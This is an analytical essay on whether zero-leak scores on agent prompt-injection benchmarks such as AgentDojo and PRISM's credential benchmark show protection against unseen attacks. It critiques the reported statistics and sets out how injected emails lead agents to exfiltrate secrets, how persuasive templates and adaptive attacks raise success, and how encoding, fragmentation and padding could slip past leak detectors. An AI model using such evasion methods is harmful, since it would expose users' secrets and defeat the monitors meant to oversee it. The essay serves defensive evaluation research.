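# Does a zero-leak benchmark result show protection against attacks the benchmark does not contain?

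## Leakage tests, deterministic defences and two kinds of claim

An AI agent is a language model that reads content and acts through tools that let it, for example, search an inbox, open files, send messages or fetch web pages. Agents often handle private data, and outsiders can often put text in front of them, for example by email. Developers therefore add defences, which here means any methods for stopping an agent from leaking secrets or following instructions that an outsider has planted in the content it reads. Researchers usually measure how well a defence works by running the agent on a benchmark, a collection of test tasks with attacks built in. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

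*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists two defences in one table, both with an attack success rate of 0.00% on the AgentDojo benchmark. One is the paper's own Sanitizer, a second language model that reads each tool result before the agent does and rewrites it to remove whatever looks like an injected instruction. The other is CaMeL, a rule-based system that, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), separates trusted control flow from untrusted data and checks security policies at each tool call.

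The Sanitizer and CaMeL have equal scores, but the scores don't support equal claims. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the Sanitizer themselves but copied CaMeL's figure from its developers' publication because they could not fully reproduce it, so the comparison calls for some care. A larger difference is the evidence behind each number. The Sanitizer's zero is a record of attacks that a language model happened to catch. CaMeL has a similar record, but its design also gives a basis for arguing about attacks that nobody ran. Judging whether a zero is evidence about such attacks requires keeping the test record separate from the argument based on design.

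### How an agent leaks a secret

*Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent to summarise the latest email. The agent also has access to the user's cloud storage, where one document contains a password. An attacker has sent an email containing instructions, and when the agent reads them, it looks up the document and emails the password to the attacker. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content the agent reads and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the inbox all reach the model in a single stream of text. Training encourages the model to prioritise some parts of the stream over others, but nothing enforces that order.

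The attacker needs a way to get instructions into the agent and a way to get the secret out, and the agent's tools provide both. A channel is any route by which information can leave, such as the final answer, a tool call, a message to another agent or even the timing of a reply.

Secrets can also leak without an attack. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a team of agents debugging software. One agent opens a configuration file containing a secret key. The key is irrelevant to the bug, but it enters the agents' shared context, and a later agent may copy it into a summary, a log or code. Evertz and colleagues likewise found that connecting a model to a tool can increase leakage even without an attacker. A defence that looks only for hostile instructions would miss these leaks because they involve none.

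A leakage benchmark counts how often an agent leaks secrets in cases like these. It gives the agent tasks to carry out and places secrets where the agent will come across them. Its designers usually group the tasks into attack categories by the kind of attack used, such as impersonating an authority. A scoring rule determines whether a run leaked. The benchmark that Tapwal and colleagues built has 2,000 tasks in 13 attack categories, and they count a leak when the final output contains one of the stored secrets. Evertz and colleagues plant a fixed string and count a leak when it appears in a message the attacker can observe. They chose a string so that scoring would not require judging what is sensitive, which depends on context (a tax office may see a social security number that an online shop should not).

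### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for the two zero results, has a wider scope. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging space, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Some of those goals are leaks, such as sending a security code to an outside address, and others are unwanted actions, such as booking a hotel or moving money. Each security case pairs one user task with one injection task from the same environment, so the total number of cases is the number of user tasks times the number of injection tasks in each environment, added up across the four.

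Sources give different totals because the benchmark has grown. Version 1.0, released in June 2024, has 629 security cases. A US government fork, *agentdojo inspect*, later added Workspace injection tasks that involve mass data exfiltration, and the main project adopted them. The Inspect Evals package of *AgentDojo*, at version 1.2.1, has 14 Workspace injection tasks, up from 6 in the original. This increase accounts for the 949 cases in the comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

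| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks, v1.0 | Cases, v1.0 | Injection tasks, v1.2.1 | Cases, v1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

(Inspect Evals list 20 user tasks for Slack, one fewer than the original paper; the total of 949 requires 21.)

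After each run, a short program scores the result by checking the state of the environment, for example, whether the email was sent or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that could hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

Even with a sound scoring rule, a low score can have causes other than protection. One Travel goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also to email out the user's personal details. It never succeeded against GPT-4o with no added defence, and the researchers found that the agent often completed only one of the two tasks. Command-R+, a weaker model also tested without an added defence, had an attack success rate of 0.95% but solved only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks. To help distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that can't carry it out, AgentDojo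 can run an injection task on its own as if the user had asked for it, a check that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as a baseline for what is achievable.

The wording of an attack also strongly affects how often it succeeds. A security case fixes the attacker's goal, and the experimenter picks a template that wraps the goal in persuasive text. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four templates on GPT-4o without a defence. A bare to-do note succeeded in 3.66% of cases, while a message posing as an important note from the user succeeded in 57.7%. Someone who had tested only the to-do note might have concluded that GPT-4o hardly needed a defence.

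For this reason Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that researchers could plug in adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or optimised against a particular defence. They did not want it to be a static benchmark, whose attacks are fixed without knowledge of the defence under test. Many evaluations nevertheless use a stock template. The table with the two zeros uses only one, the important note, so its 949 cases vary the task and the goal but not the method of persuasion. With a second stock template, the Sanitizer's average was 0.01%.

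### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Developers and reviewers often call a defence or its results "deterministic". The word has at least three meanings in this field, and only one of them implies a guarantee about all attacks, although the word sounds like such a guarantee.

A system is deterministic in the weakest sense if it gives the same outcome on every run. Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model takes the likeliest word every time, or very nearly. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports AgentDojo runs on 13 models at this setting. Repeatability makes a measurement easier to trust, but the repeated outcome can be a leak. Evertz and colleagues ran their email attack 100 times on each of two Llama models at a temperature of 0.01, the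 lowest available to them, and it succeeded in 99% of attempts.

"Deterministic" can also describe how a defence enforces its decisions. In this kind of defence, a monitor outside the model allows or denies each tool call by fixed rules, even if an attack has manipulated the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places CaMeL in this family, along with FIDES, Progent, RTBAS and FORGE. Fixed rules remove one source of doubt, because an attacker cannot gain an exception through clever wording, but the rules can still be wrong or apply too late.

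*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small example called Late Fence. An agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and then asks the monitor to withdraw its sending tool for the rest of the run. Between reading the secret and losing the tool, the agent has both the secret and the means to send it, so an instruction in the email can take effect. Withdrawing the tool before the first untrusted read closes this gap, though the monitor enforces its rule every time in both versions.

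Measurements show the same weakness. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter, which makes the agent commit to a short list of tools before it sees any untrusted content. The filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It could not reduce the rate to zero because in 17% of cases the tools required for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack.

The strongest meaning concerns a statement that is true of every attack in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see, control and know. Such a statement is a guarantee if it is proved from stated assumptions. Dongol proves one for the fence in the example above. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and does so no later than the first untrusted read, then injected calls reveal nothing to the attacker beyond what the task itself could reveal. The theorem covers an attacker who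 chooses which texts the model mistakes for instructions and when the model acts on them, but it assumes that each injection is a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a different guarantee for agents written in a special programming language. The guarantee is a form of noninterference, which means that what an attacker observes does not depend on the secret. One variant holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The theorem is probabilistic, so the model inside the agent may answer differently from run to run. Repeatable output is neither necessary nor sufficient for a guarantee.

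When a rule-enforced system scores zero on repeated runs, readers can mistake the measurement for a proof. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the headline security figures for this family of systems come almost entirely from static benchmarks. CaMeL's 0.00 is also a static benchmark result. As a measurement, it has the same standing as the Sanitizer's score, and any stronger claim has to rest on CaMeL's design and an argument about that design.

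### The two claims

Let *a* stand for an attack, meaning the content an attacker plants together with the task during which the agent meets it. For a given defended agent, write L(*a*) = 1 if the agent can leak under that attack and L(*a*) = 0 if it cannot, and suppose for simplicity that everyone agrees on what counts as a leak. Let B be the finite set of attacks in the benchmark. The benchmark claim is:

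L(*a*) = 0 for each *a* in B.

One run per attack settles this claim if the agent's behaviour is repeatable, but if the behaviour is partly random, a set of runs without leaks is only evidence for the claim.

Now let A be the class of all attacks that a threat model permits, and let H be a list of assumptions about the system, for example that the model can reach its tools only through the monitor. The guarantee is:

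If H holds, then L(*a*) = 0 for each *a* in A.

When A contains attacks outside B, the benchmark claim does not entail the guarantee. For example, a monitor could hold a list of every injected text in the benchmark, halt the agent whenever the agent reads one of them, and otherwise do nothing. This defence would score zero on B in every run, and fixed rules outside the model would enforce that result. But the agent would be as exposed as before to any attack not on the list, so the benchmark claim would be true of this defence and the guarantee would be false.

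Nobody would deploy such a list, and the Sanitizer is surely better than one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the same instructions for it on four benchmarks, which is some reason to think it recognises more than a few familiar phrases. But that reason comes from how the Sanitizer works and where else its developers tested it. Both the Sanitizer and the list have zero leaks on B, so that result alone cannot distinguish them. Debenedetti and colleagues make a similar point about security testing in general: for any specific attack, it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops it.

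A benchmark cannot grow until B covers A for any realistic threat model. There are about 6 × 10^197 possible emails of exactly 100 characters using the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, and AgentDojo has 949 cases. Dongol states that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds. A proof can cover every attack in A without testing each one because it relies on a property they all share, for instance that each must go through a tool the monitor has already withdrawn. Tapwal and colleagues describe their own zero as "no observed leakage on our benchmark", which makes only the benchmark claim.

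The guarantee does imply a score of zero if every attack in B also belongs to A and H holds during the test. A system with a proved guarantee is therefore still worth benchmarking, mostly to check that H holds and that the software matches the model in the proof.

A single leak can refute either claim. If the attack that caused it is in B, the benchmark claim is false. If the attack is in A and H held at the time, the guarantee is false, and there must be a mistake in the proof or in its description of the agent. An attack in A but outside B can therefore refute the guarantee while the benchmark score stays at 0.00. If H did not hold, perhaps because the agent was running a browser that bypassed the monitor, the theorem remains true even though the secret leaked.

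## How one method reached zero leaks in 2,000 tasks

PRISM, the defence that Tapwal and colleagues published in May 2026, monitors a language model's output as the model produces it and stops the output when it begins to look like a secret. It is a statistical detector, and its design does not make leaks impossible. Any argument that it protects against unseen attacks must therefore rest on how it detects secrets and how its developers tested it, and they published a good deal about both.

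### The pipeline and the detector

The test system has four agents that work in a fixed order, each running a different small open model. A Planner (Llama 3.1 8B) breaks the task into steps, a Researcher (Gemma 2 9B) looks up information, a Coder (Qwen 2.5 7B) writes code and an Executor (Mistral 7B) produces the final answer. Their six tools let them read and search files, look up configuration settings, query a database, call outside services and run code. The system adds each agent's output to a shared context that later agents read, and it never removes anything from that context. The attacker controls only the task prompt.

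Suppose that, once a secret is in the shared context, each later agent *j* repeats it with probability p_j, and treat these chances as independent. The probability that at least one later agent repeats it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

If three later agents each repeat a secret 20% of the time, at least one would leak it 49% of the time. Tapwal and colleagues call this propagation amplification. They attach a separate copy of PRISM to each agent to stop secrets before they reach the shared context.

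Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. PRISM calculates 16 features at each step. Some describe those probabilities, for example how uncertain the model is and how much probability falls on a few tokens. Others describe the text so far, such as whether it contains something shaped like an access key. A few describe the context, including whether the agent has just used a tool and whether the risk has been rising. PRISM then combines the features into a risk score between 0 and 1:

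r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b))

Here *f* is the list of feature values, *w* is a list of weights learned from examples, and *b* is a constant, −2.195. If the weighted sum w·f is zero, the score is 0.10. The sum must reach about 1.35 for a score of 0.30 and about 2.60 for a score of 0.60. The largest weights are for credential-shaped text (0.883), concentrated probability (0.778) and low uncertainty (0.554). Seven of the 16 features received zero weight, and removing them changed none of the reported results.

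PRISM lets the token pass if the score is below 0.30 and replaces it with a mask if the score is from 0.30 up to 0.60. At 0.60 or above, PRISM halts the output and inserts a redaction mark.

After the agent finishes writing, a final check splits the output into overlapping eight-character sequences, converts each into a hash (a fixed-length code), and compares the hashes with those of the known secrets. This check added no detections on the benchmark, so the risk score alone must explain the zero leaks.

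### Results across the 13 categories

The benchmark simulates a company's files and databases, which contain 40 secrets such as passwords and access keys. Each task targets one to three of them. The tasks have three levels of pressure: 700 are mostly ordinary requests, 660 are partly adversarial, and 640 are open attempts to extract credentials.

With no defence, the pipeline leaked at least one secret in 71.2% of tasks. Pressure made little difference, with leaks in 70.4% of low-pressure tasks and 73.5% of high-pressure ones. Tapwal and colleagues also tested eight other defences. The best was Span Tagger, a trained model that labels sensitive stretches of finished text, and it still leaked in 15.0% of tasks. PRISM leaked in none, whatever the category or level of pressure. Five of the categories show how much the other results varied:

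| Attack category | Tasks | No defence | Span Tagger | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service debugging | 139 | 83.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Encoded leak | 151 | 82.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Authority impersonation | 155 | 72.3% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Role play | 138 | 59.4% | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Several methods combined | 151 | 46.6% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| All 13 categories | 2,000 | 71.2% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

Span Tagger also has a zero in this table, for the 139 service-debugging tasks, the category in which the undefended pipeline leaked most often. It would have had a zero-leak result on a benchmark of only those tasks, yet it leaked in nearly a quarter of the encoded-leak tasks. PRISM's zeros in thirteen categories are much better evidence than a zero in one, but a claim about a fourteenth category still needs some reason to expect PRISM to work as well there.

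Tapwal and colleagues trained PRISM on 195 tasks from a simulated healthcare company, then tested it on a simulated payments company without changing its weights or thresholds. The two companies had no secrets in common, so PRISM can't have reached zero leaks by memorising the secrets in the test. However, changing the company introduced new secrets in a new setting, not necessarily new kinds of attack. The researchers do not report keeping any attack category out of training, so this was not a test on a held-out category.

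### What the entropy theorem proves

Tapwal and colleagues offer a more general reason, a theorem about entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. Entropy is zero when the model is sure of one token and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Dividing entropy by log V puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model gives the next token of a secret a probability of at least *q*, where *q* is greater than 1/V. The theorem states that the entropy H at that step satisfies:

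H ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) log(V − 1)

where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The proof is short. If one token has probability *q*, the entropy is highest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other V − 1 tokens, and the right-hand side is the entropy in that case. A larger *q* makes the bound lower. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the formula gives about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale when *q* is 0.8 and about 0.13 when *q* is 0.9. (The published values are 0.254 and 0.153. The second looks like a slip, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

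A model outputs a ten-token secret in full about 35% of the time if it assigns each token a probability of 0.9, but only about once in a thousand attempts if it assigns each a probability of 0.5. A model that copies secrets reliably must therefore assign each token a high probability, and the theorem shows that such a model has low entropy.

The theorem shows that copying implies low entropy, but it does not prove that the detector fires. A detector has to infer copying from low entropy, and plenty of ordinary text has low entropy too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and the lowest values typically belonged to word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. *WaterMod* (2025) also reports lower entropy for code than for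 ordinary prose, which matters because PRISM's pipeline writes code.

Text that a model generates with high confidence is not always copied, either. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) collected six-token stretches in which a Pythia model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of them had an exact match in the model's training data. This is indirect evidence, because copying from training data differs from copying a password out of the shared context.

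In PRISM's training runs, the entropy of leaking and clean outputs overlapped. Outputs that leaked had a mean entropy of 0.094 and clean outputs had a mean of 0.183, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both groups. Tapwal and colleagues write that PRISM intervenes when entropy falls below 0.254. The mean for clean outputs is already below that threshold, so an alarm based on entropy alone would often go off when nothing had leaked.

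PRISM's actual rule avoids this problem by also using other features, but the theorem places no limits on them, so a secret can come out with very low entropy while the weighted sum stays below 2.60. This is a practical concern. When the researchers removed the detector's three strongest indicators of credential-shaped text, PRISM missed 4 of 26 leaking tasks, even though the features that track entropy were still active. Tapwal and colleagues caution that the theorem does not guarantee universal detection.

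They also ran the opposite ablation, keeping only the seven features that PRISM can compute from text, and the leak rate rose to 1.4%. A company that rents a closed model and cannot see its token probabilities would be in roughly this position. The zero-leak result therefore applies to a version of PRISM with access to the model's internals, not to the version that many companies could run.

A corollary of the theorem is that an attacker who tries to keep entropy high lowers the model's accuracy on each token, and so needs a longer output to transmit the same secret. PRISM could detect the extra length. The argument assumes that the attacker transmits fixed content in this way, so it does not cover one who adds predictable padding or random noise to disturb the measurements.

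Another result makes the theorem less relevant to the zero-leak result than it first appears. In a smaller analysis of where PRISM intervened, 18 of the 25 first halts (72%) came while the Planner was writing. The Planner comes first in the pipeline and had not retrieved any secrets, so it had none to copy. Tapwal and colleagues interpret these halts as an early response to high-risk intent. Such halts may well be useful, since stopping a bad plan keeps the secret out of the context altogether. But they mean PRISM was often reacting to how a plan for a risky task reads, which the theorem does not address. An unfamiliar attack that led to an ordinary-looking plan would get past this stage, and the later copies of PRISM would have to catch the secret.

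### Disguised secrets and the stated limits

The most direct evidence about unfamiliar leaks comes from a test in which Tapwal and colleagues disguised secrets with eight text transformations, such as extra spacing, different separators and simple character encodings. PRISM detected every secret in its original form and at least 95.9% under each transformation. The detection rate of the scanner detect-secrets fell from 98.6% to 4.1% under one transformation.

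PRISM's percentages fit a sample of 74 outputs, in which case 95.9% means it missed three. Some of the other rows must come from a different sample. Span Tagger's lowest rate, for example, is 0.5%, but one output out of 74 would be 1.4%. The comparison between defences is therefore less exact than it looks.

A more important limitation is that the researchers seem, from their description, to have altered the secrets after the agents had written their outputs. If so, the token probabilities still came from plain copying, which would explain why PRISM's average risk score stayed between 0.749 and 0.751. The probabilities might be quite different if an attacker persuaded an agent to write the disguised version itself. The test is good evidence that PRISM doesn't depend on the exact spelling of a secret, but weaker evidence that it protects against attackers who ask for disguised output.

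Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that they did not evaluate adaptive attackers, including those who use encoding, fragmentation, noise, padding or rewording that preserves the meaning. They add that agents which deliberately conceal information, or split a secret across several steps, may cause failures that token-level monitoring cannot catch. The benchmark is synthetic, and nobody has tried PRISM on logs from real deployments. The evidence supports these caveats better than it supports their claim, in the discussion of the transformation test, that an attacker who slightly reformats a credential remains "completely detectable by PRISM".

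The scoring rule counts a leak only if the secret appears in plain text, so the zero does not rule out encoded copies, even though one of the 13 categories is called "encoded leak". By contrast, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a direct test of how another detector of leaked credentials handles unfamiliar disguises. The researchers kept the test suite of encodings, fragmentation and paraphrase entirely out of the training of the detector's activation probe.

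### Whether the reported figures agree

PRISM leaked no secrets, even though its recall was 0.712. Recall normally means the share of real leaks that a detector catches, so this figure suggests that PRISM missed 29% of them.

Tapwal and colleagues give two incompatible explanations of how PRISM had zero leaks with a recall of 71.2%. In one appendix, they define recall as the share of leaking tasks in which the risk score triggered before the hash check ran. By that definition, the hash check would have had to catch about 410 of the 1,424 tasks that leaked without a defense, but they also report that it added no detections. In another appendix, they write that recall counts individual suspicious passages, some of which PRISM can miss while still preventing the release of a whole secret. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why PRISM's recall exactly equals the share of tasks that leaked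 without a defense.

A simpler explanation seems to be that the researchers calculated recall by dividing the number of leaks prevented by all 2,000 tasks, including the 576 that did not leak even without a defence. For eight of the nine defences, the reported recall equals the leak rate without a defence minus the leak rate with it. For Span Tagger, 71.2% minus 15.0% is 56.2%, and its reported recall is 0.562. Dividing instead by the 1,424 tasks that leaked without a defence gives a recall of 1.000 for PRISM and 0.789 for Span Tagger. If this explanation is correct, the reported recall is not evidence against the zero-leak result, and both published explanations are wrong.

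The figures for modified outputs are harder to reconcile. According to the zone counts, 67.9% of outputs scored 0.60 or above, where PRISM is supposed to halt, and another 9.2% fell in the masking zone. PRISM should have changed about 77% of outputs, but the reported figure is 10.7%. It is also hard to see how changing so few outputs could have prevented leaks in 71.2% of tasks. If both figures are correct, at least 60.5% of tasks leaked without PRISM and did not leak with it, even though PRISM modified nothing in them.

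The early halts might account for part of the gap. If PRISM stops the Planner, the secret may never reach the Executor, and the Executor's final answer could then count as unmodified. But then the reported utility of 89.3%, the share of outputs that passed unchanged, would be a poor measure of whether users got a useful answer. Early halts also can't explain the result for Span Tagger, which works only on finished text. It supposedly modified 0.4% of outputs while cutting the leak rate by 56 points, so the problem probably lies in how the researchers counted modifications.

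The reported false-positive rate of zero is also hard to reconcile with the scores, because 30.8% of clean tasks, or about 177, scored between 0.65 and 0.75. Tapwal and colleagues write that PRISM sanitises these outputs without fully halting them. Under the published rule, PRISM would halt them, and even sanitising them would change clean outputs.

Several smaller figures are also inconsistent. *The GRIM test* (Brown, 2016) describes a way to check whether a reported average is possible for the stated sample size. A leak rate has to correspond to a whole number of tasks, and nine of the 13 undefended category rates do not.

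| Reported figure | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|
| 80.5% of 166 configuration-review tasks leaked | 133 tasks would be 80.1%, and 134 would be 80.7% |
| A quarter of all risk scores are 0.183 or lower | Only 22.9% of scores are reported as below 0.30 |
| 85.1% of leaking tasks and 30.8% of clean tasks score above 0.65, about 1,389 in all | Only 1,359 tasks are reported as scoring 0.60 or above |
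| PRISM made one error on a 59-task test set, with an accuracy of 0.957 | One error in 59 gives 0.983, while 0.957 fits a test set of 23 |

Some of these may have innocent causes, such as failed runs omitted from a total or figures left over from an earlier draft. The main leak rates are consistent with the category data, since the category sizes add up to 2,000 and the weighted category rates reproduce the overall 71.2% and 15.0%. No table shows a leak by the full version of PRISM on the main benchmark. It is reasonable to believe that PRISM leaked rarely or never on these tasks, although even a perfectly recorded 0 out of 2,000 would be compatible with a small true leak rate.

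The disagreements cast more doubt on the claim that PRISM reached zero leaks without losing much useful output. A filter that deleted every output would also score zero. Reaching zero by changing a tenth of outputs would take impressive precision in picking out secrets, but if PRISM halted or masked three-quarters of them, the result is much less surprising, particularly on a benchmark where most tasks leak. A precise detector of copied secrets might also work against new kinds of attack, in which case it would protect better than a method that tends to halt tasks like those in the benchmark. The published figures fit either explanation, and deciding between them would require the output of each task with and without PRISM, along with a record of where each halt occurred.

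## What zero leaks in a fixed number of trials can show

Tapwal and colleagues report that PRISM leaked in none of the 2,000 tasks. Even if that count is correct, PRISM's true leak rate, the share of tasks that would leak if the test went on indefinitely with tasks of the same sort, could still be above zero. A defence that leaks once in 10,000 tasks will usually complete 2,000 without a leak. Statistics can put an upper limit on the rate, but that limit applies only to attacks from the same source as the ones in the test.

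### The upper bound after zero leaks

Let *p* be the leak rate, and suppose that each of *n* tasks leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each task has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a result rules out any rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives a clean test therefore satisfies:

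(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. It is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Trials without a leak | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 134 | 2.21% | 2.24% |
| 949 | 0.315% | 0.316% |
| 2,000 | 0.150% | 0.150% |

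The bound for PRISM's whole benchmark is about 0.15%. The smallest attack category, hypothetical framing, has 134 tasks, so its bound is about 2.2%. For the bounds to hold for all 13 categories at once, each needs a higher confidence level, which raises the smallest category's bound to about 4.1%.

A bound of 0.15% means if PRISM's true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of tests like this one would end without a leak. It does not mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.15%, because that chance also depends on what one believed about PRISM beforehand. Smaller rates remain quite plausible. At a rate of one leak in 2,000 tasks, 37% of tests this size would end without a leak.

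PRISM could prevent a leak only in the 1,424 tasks that leaked without a defence. Zero leaks among those tasks gives an upper bound of 0.21% on the share of would-be leaks that PRISM misses. In the category that combines several attack methods, only about 70 of the 151 tasks leaked without a defence, so the bound on missed leaks is 4.2%.

Some common methods of calculating a confidence interval break down when every result is zero. The bootstrap draws a new sample of 2,000 from the observed results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the leak rate. It does this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. If every observed result is zero, every new sample is all zeros too, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The textbook normal interval has the same flaw. Its formula is:

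p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, and when it is zero, everything after the ± sign is zero too. Both methods would give the same interval after five clean tasks as after 2,000.

Tapwal and colleagues used the bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and found that PRISM's interval did not overlap with any other defence's. That comparison is sound, since Span Tagger's interval runs from about 13.5% to 16.6%, far above any reasonable upper bound for PRISM. But the bootstrap can't show how far above zero PRISM's own rate might be. The Wilson interval can, and Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it for all the leak rates in AgentCIScope, their privacy benchmark for agents. With no leaks in *n* tasks, the Wilson interval's upper end is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For 2,000 tasks this is 0.19%, slightly higher than 0.15% mainly because the Wilson interval is two-sided and leaves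 only 2.5% above its upper end.

### Where the tasks come from

The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from some population, and the bound applies only to that population. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from. Designers write the tasks they can think of, or generate them with a language model, and then often filter them.

AgentCIScope shows how filtering changes the population of tasks. In each task, an agent does office work, such as sending an engineering manager an update on job applicants, from files that also contain information the recipient should not see, such as a note about one applicant's criminal record. The pressure to leak comes from the wording of the request, which might ask for a complete account or exact quotations, rather than from instructions planted by an outsider. Guo and colleagues first ran each draft task on a surrogate agent, GPT-5.6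 Sol in a software framework called OpenClaw, and kept only the tasks on which it leaked. The 936 remaining tasks are harder than ordinary office work, so leak rates on them do not estimate leak rates in an office. A zero on this benchmark would be impressive, but the resulting bound would apply to tasks on which one particular agent had already leaked.

Tasks that share a scenario also tend to leak together, so a thousand variations on one scenario are worth much less than a thousand scenarios. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If tasks come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then *n* tasks carry about as much information as this number of independent tasks:

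n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Tapwal and colleagues write that they created each task at three levels of pressure. If so, their benchmark contains about 667 scenarios in three versions each, although the real grouping must be less regular because the levels have unequal numbers of tasks. If the correlation ρ were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 1,000 and the bound would double to 0.30%. If ρ were 1, the bound would be 0.45%. The zero-leak results cannot provide an estimate of ρ because they never vary. The estimate would have to come from other data, such as the runs without a defence.

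AgentDojo has a more extreme version of this problem. Its 949 cases pair 97 user tasks with 35 attacker goals. If a defence's success depends mostly on the goal, the benchmark has closer to 35 trials than 949, and the upper bound after zero leaks is 8.2%. The comparison of the Sanitizer and CaMeL used a single template, so as a test of how well they work against other templates it has a sample size of one, for which the upper bound is 95%.

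### Reruns and attackers

Rerunning the same benchmark does not lower the bound on the leak rate if the system is repeatable, because every rerun has to reproduce the first run. Five runs of PRISM's benchmark would produce 10,000 results, but the last 8,000 would only confirm that the system is repeatable. The bound would stay at 0.15% instead of falling to 0.03%, which is what the rule of three gives for 10,000 independent results.

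Reruns are more useful when the model's answers are partly random, because they show how often each task leaks. But this evidence accumulates slowly, since five clean runs of one task are still compatible with a leak rate of up to 45% on it. Those runs also provide no evidence about attacks outside the benchmark.

The bound also depends on future attacks coming from the same source in the same proportions, and on the defended system staying the same. Even a change in the surrounding software can alter the leak rate. The model Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of AgentCIScope tasks when it ran in the Claude Code framework and in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw.

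The assumption about future attacks is especially doubtful because attackers choose inputs that work. Suppose one in 10,000 possible attacks always gets past a defence and the rest never do. A random sample of 2,000 attacks would include no successful attack 82% of the time, so the defence would probably score zero leaks. Its average leak rate over all possible attacks would be only 0.01%. But because the defence is repeatable, an attacker who finds one successful attack can keep using it, with a leak rate of 100%, until someone changes the system.

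In a related setting, AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, compared ways to jailbreak frontier models, which means making them comply with harmful requests. For each model, it made roughly 50,000 attempts using fixed templates such as ciphers and role play, and the confirmed success rate was at most 0.2%. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, in which an attacking model rewrote its prompt after each refusal. Those that succeeded usually did so within one or two rewrites. The 50,000 attempts leave very little statistical uncertainty about the templates' success rate, but that rate was a poor guide to how well an attacker could do by responding to refusals.

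Narisetty and colleagues similarly criticise how people interpreted static benchmarks for an earlier generation of prompt injection defences. They write that the benchmarks measured "resistance to a known attack set", but that people took the results to show resistance to attackers.

### Counting categories instead of tasks

Any claim about a kind of attack that the benchmark lacks requires generalising from the attack categories it contains to a new one. For that purpose, PRISM's benchmark provides 13 observations, one for each category, and adding tasks within those categories does not increase that number.

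This matters more because leak rates can differ between categories by much more than chance would explain. Span Tagger had zero leaks in 139 service debugging tasks. If it had leaked there at its overall rate of 15.0%, the probability of that result would have been 0.85^139, or less than one in a billion.

VentureBeat describes a similar contrast in Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed, even without added safeguards. If the attempts are treated as independent trials, that result gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate. In a system where the model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. The bound may well be right for the coding environment, but the success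 rate in the graphical interface system was about 12 times as high.

Leak rates also vary with the kind of information. On average, the 12 agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences but only 17.1% of protected credit card details. The secrets in PRISM's benchmark are all credentials, so its zero-leak result is not evidence about more ordinary private information.

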